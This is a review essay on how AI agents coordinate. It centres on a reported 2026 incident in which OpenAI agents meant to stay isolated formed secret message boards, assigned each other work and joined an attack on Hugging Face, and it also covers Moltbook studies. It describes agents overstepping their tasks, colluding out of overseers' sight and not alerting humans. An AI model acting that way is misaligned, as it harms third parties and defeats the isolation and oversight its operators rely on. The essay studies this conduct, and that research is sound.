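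Each argument is stronger for different findings. The second is convincing about percentages and about which library or failure ranks first, because those results changed whenever researchers varied the conditions. It is less good at explaining why agents running on much newer models still fail to ask questions and check claims. A developer can reasonably use the 14 modes as a first checklist for a new system, but should count that system's failures again and run a single agent on the same tasks. Nobody has yet published that comparison for several libraries and several current models at once, which would show how many of the remaining failures come from working in a team.

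## What agents did when no library set the rules

In the systems described so far, a developer or researcher decided which agents would work together and how they would exchange messages. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI made those decisions among themselves. OpenAI had given each agent a cybersecurity task and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

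In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report alongside theirs.

### How isolated agents found one another

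The tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness offered no way in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which all fetched software from the same package store. Agents with impossible tasks searched the store for another way to proceed and noticed traces of other agents' activity.

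Late on 8 July, one agent decided that its task had no solution and left a note in the store asking for ideas. The note became a message board, where 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Some agents had started another board about five hours before this one, but the note's author did not know about it, and it attracted far less traffic.

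Impossible tasks and long runs both seem to have led agents to use the board. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

The agents' training had prepared them to work together without a script. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI traces the first note between agents to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked others to upload a file it needed. The company believes that agents learned to collaborate through an official tool and then began to do so through improvised channels, which training sometimes rewarded.

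In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) recreated the first step with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half of them could not finish their task because, according to a note in their files, another agent had received their key by mistake. A configuration file listed a message board, but nobody told the agents to use it. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request and all 35 read other agents' posts. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

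In a version with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. That version also mentioned scoring, so the higher share does not show that the rule encouraged posting. The agents could also read each other's posts, so their decisions were not independent. No agent with a key opened the board in any version, and no agent received help. The experiment reproduced the request for help but not the cooperation that followed in July.

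### How one agent became a coordinator

About ten hours after the first note, a new agent introduced itself on the board. It had the same task as the board's founder and much more compute left in its budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and noted in its own reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work, though no person or program had given it this role.

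While it was active, the coordinator sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was about 20% on 9 July and 5% by 11 July, when others were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues call these figures uncertain because they combine two ways of identifying an assignment. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 48%.

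The coordinator was therefore much less central than an orchestrator such as Magentic-One's, which directs all the other agents. Direct orders also seem to have been a minor reason for joining the attack. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 sought information about how their work would be graded. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

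More than 90% of the 533 agents on the board before the attack took part in it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that a few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

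### Holds, vetoes and owners

The investigators sorted about 70,000 messages, not counting files, into types. In just over half, an agent shared information or replied to another agent. Another 27% were questions or requests, and 5% were explicitly about coordination. Some coordination messages used words that had acquired a fixed meaning on the board. An "owner" was the agent responsible for a piece of work. Agents wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, and VETO or STOP to call off an action.

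In one case, a team had agreed that only agent B could write to a shared file. The file disappeared, and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed the plan. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

These conventions also broke down. One agent proposed a riskier action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. No program enforced the rules, so they worked only if other agents read the messages in time and complied. AutoGen's chess-playing agents had a similar problem when the developers removed the agent that checked moves and relied on prompts alone.

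Agents could also veto actions on ethical grounds. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The first agent obeyed, although both were involved in hacking at the time.

Other conventions spread by imitation. The first agent to create a personal mailbox received no messages in it. Five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long. Other agents copied it, and by the end of 13 July agents had exchanged about 19,500 messages through mailboxes. On that last day, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in total. One agent seems to have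 acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

### Agents that risked their own task

Each agent had its own task to pass, but many ran experiments that could end their own run and would mainly benefit others. In an early case, an agent with little budget left volunteered for a test while others watched the board for its report. It never posted again, and the others warned against repeating the test.

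The coordinator later assigned some agents to recruit volunteers. These recruiters looked for agents close to the end of their budgets and sometimes pressured them. When one agent tried to delay a test it had promised to run, another told it "please honor commit", and the first agent apparently gave in. But the agent that invented one type of experiment cancelled its own just before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high for the expected benefit.

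Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing, and they found few explicit trades of favours. In their reasoning, some agents described their help as altruistic. However, many volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they may have given up little by volunteering. Most were also copies of one model trained in collaboration, and agents from different developers might be less generous.

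### What the investigators could and could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could read only a small part themselves and delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

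The message counts and quoted posts are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did. In a random sample of 100 messages, an analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and the investigators estimate that they had records of over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

They had no access to the research model and could not test how it would behave in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They also found it hard to judge how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

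### Agents and their owners on Moltbook

Agents can also meet on platforms people have built for them. Hugging Face hosts spaces where anyone can add an agent to a group that coordinates through a shared message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). The most studied platform is Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026 and had more than 150,000 registered agents within three days.

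Early studies found human-like social structure among the agents. Lin and colleagues, cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), concluded that the agents formed communities around topics without human intervention. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns seen in human communities. But owners could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let people post as any agent, so some of this structure may have come from humans.

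Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. Moltbook's agents typically wake every four hours or more, read the site and decide whether to post. Their posts should therefore come at fairly regular intervals, unless an owner intervenes. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average time between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those times. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

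The measure probably undercounts autonomous agents. An agent that wakes on a perfect schedule and posts with probability p each time has a CoV of √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. A long interruption can distort the measure even more. Twenty intervals of 4 hours and one of 48 hours give a CoV of about 1.5, which would classify an otherwise perfectly regular agent as human-influenced.

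Li tested the classification using a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook, after which all agents had to log in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the shutdown were irregular, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. Elsewhere, Li attributes a high share of regular accounts over the following days to autonomous agents resuming first. The two figures cover different periods and may both be correct, but the explanations conflict, so the shutdown provides only weak support for the method.

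Li also traced six widely reported phenomena, including a mock religion about crustaceans, to their earliest posts. None began with an account that the timing measure classed as autonomous, but this result is only as reliable as that measure. Two other findings do not depend on it. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, nearly all of them on one day. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented in return only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks.

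*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise suggests that the agents may imitate human behaviour only superficially, without sustained exchange. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) summarises earlier work in which agents' behaviour depended mainly on a file describing their personality and much less on feedback from other agents. Giving many agents a place to talk is evidently not enough to make them coordinate. The agents at OpenAI also shared a problem and could help each other with it.

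Such coordination can also serve a purpose people have chosen. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment, prompted partly by the OpenAI incident, in which researchers gave similar agents a research problem and left them to work on it. The agents succeeded where the researchers' earlier tools had not.

### Scripted and unscripted groups compared

| | The 2023 libraries | The OpenAI board | Moltbook |
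|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | The developer or user assigns them | Agents choose work or accept it from others | The owner can describe the agent's personality in a file |
| Who speaks next | Fixed turns, a manager's choice or the arrival of a document | Any agent at any time | Each agent on its own schedule, or when its owner prompts it |
| Who sees what | The library's rules decide | Any agent that finds the board can read it | Agents read public posts |
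| Who belongs | A team chosen before the run | Any agent that finds the board | Any registered agent |
| Who checks | A reviewer, a tester or a program | Any agent that tries to repeat a result | Nobody in particular |
| What ends the exchange | A code word, a limit or the last role | Nothing; agents leave when their own runs end | Nothing |

Some of what happened on the OpenAI board resembled earlier findings about scripted groups. In the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents often kept a mistaken view of the question. The agents at OpenAI had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the grader would examine how they had reached their answers. Hundreds of them organised days of work around this belief. The belief was hard to correct because an agent stopped running once it submitted its work, so it could not report the result.

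Errors also passed between agents in ordinary messages, as in the libraries. One agent wrongly predicted when a wave of system resets would come and persuaded others to speed up their plans. But agents also challenged several such predictions, and often reproduced a technical result before relying on it. They could run the code that others posted. The agents in the recent study of work across organisations did no such checking, and often could not open each other's sources. Access to the evidence may therefore matter more for checking than having a reviewer agent.

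Agents at OpenAI asked for help more readily than the library studies suggested they would. Failure to ask for clarification is one of MAST's 14 failure modes, and the agents working for different organisations often contacted nobody. The board at OpenAI began with a request for help. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the 1,200 participants were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, and most of them could not solve their task alone.

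Laboratory tests of collusion also provided little evidence that agents would act on this scale. Nakamura and colleagues found only weak evidence of harmful choices when they gave pairs of agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The OpenAI agents, by contrast, had impossible tasks, days to work and hundreds of potential partners. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) argues that alignment tests usually look for one kind of misbehaviour in a single run, whereas this incident involved several kinds, some fairly minor, that built on each other over thousands of runs.

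Researchers could hardly have observed the self-sacrifice using libraries like ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents work together on one product and have no individual results to give up. Studying it would require a group in which each agent has its own score and can choose whether to help the others.

The incident does not show how often agents would organise themselves in this way. It involved one company and mainly one research model, and the agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's researchers had seen other improvised boards since May, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports from other companies. But nobody has counted the cases in which agents could have started a board and did not.
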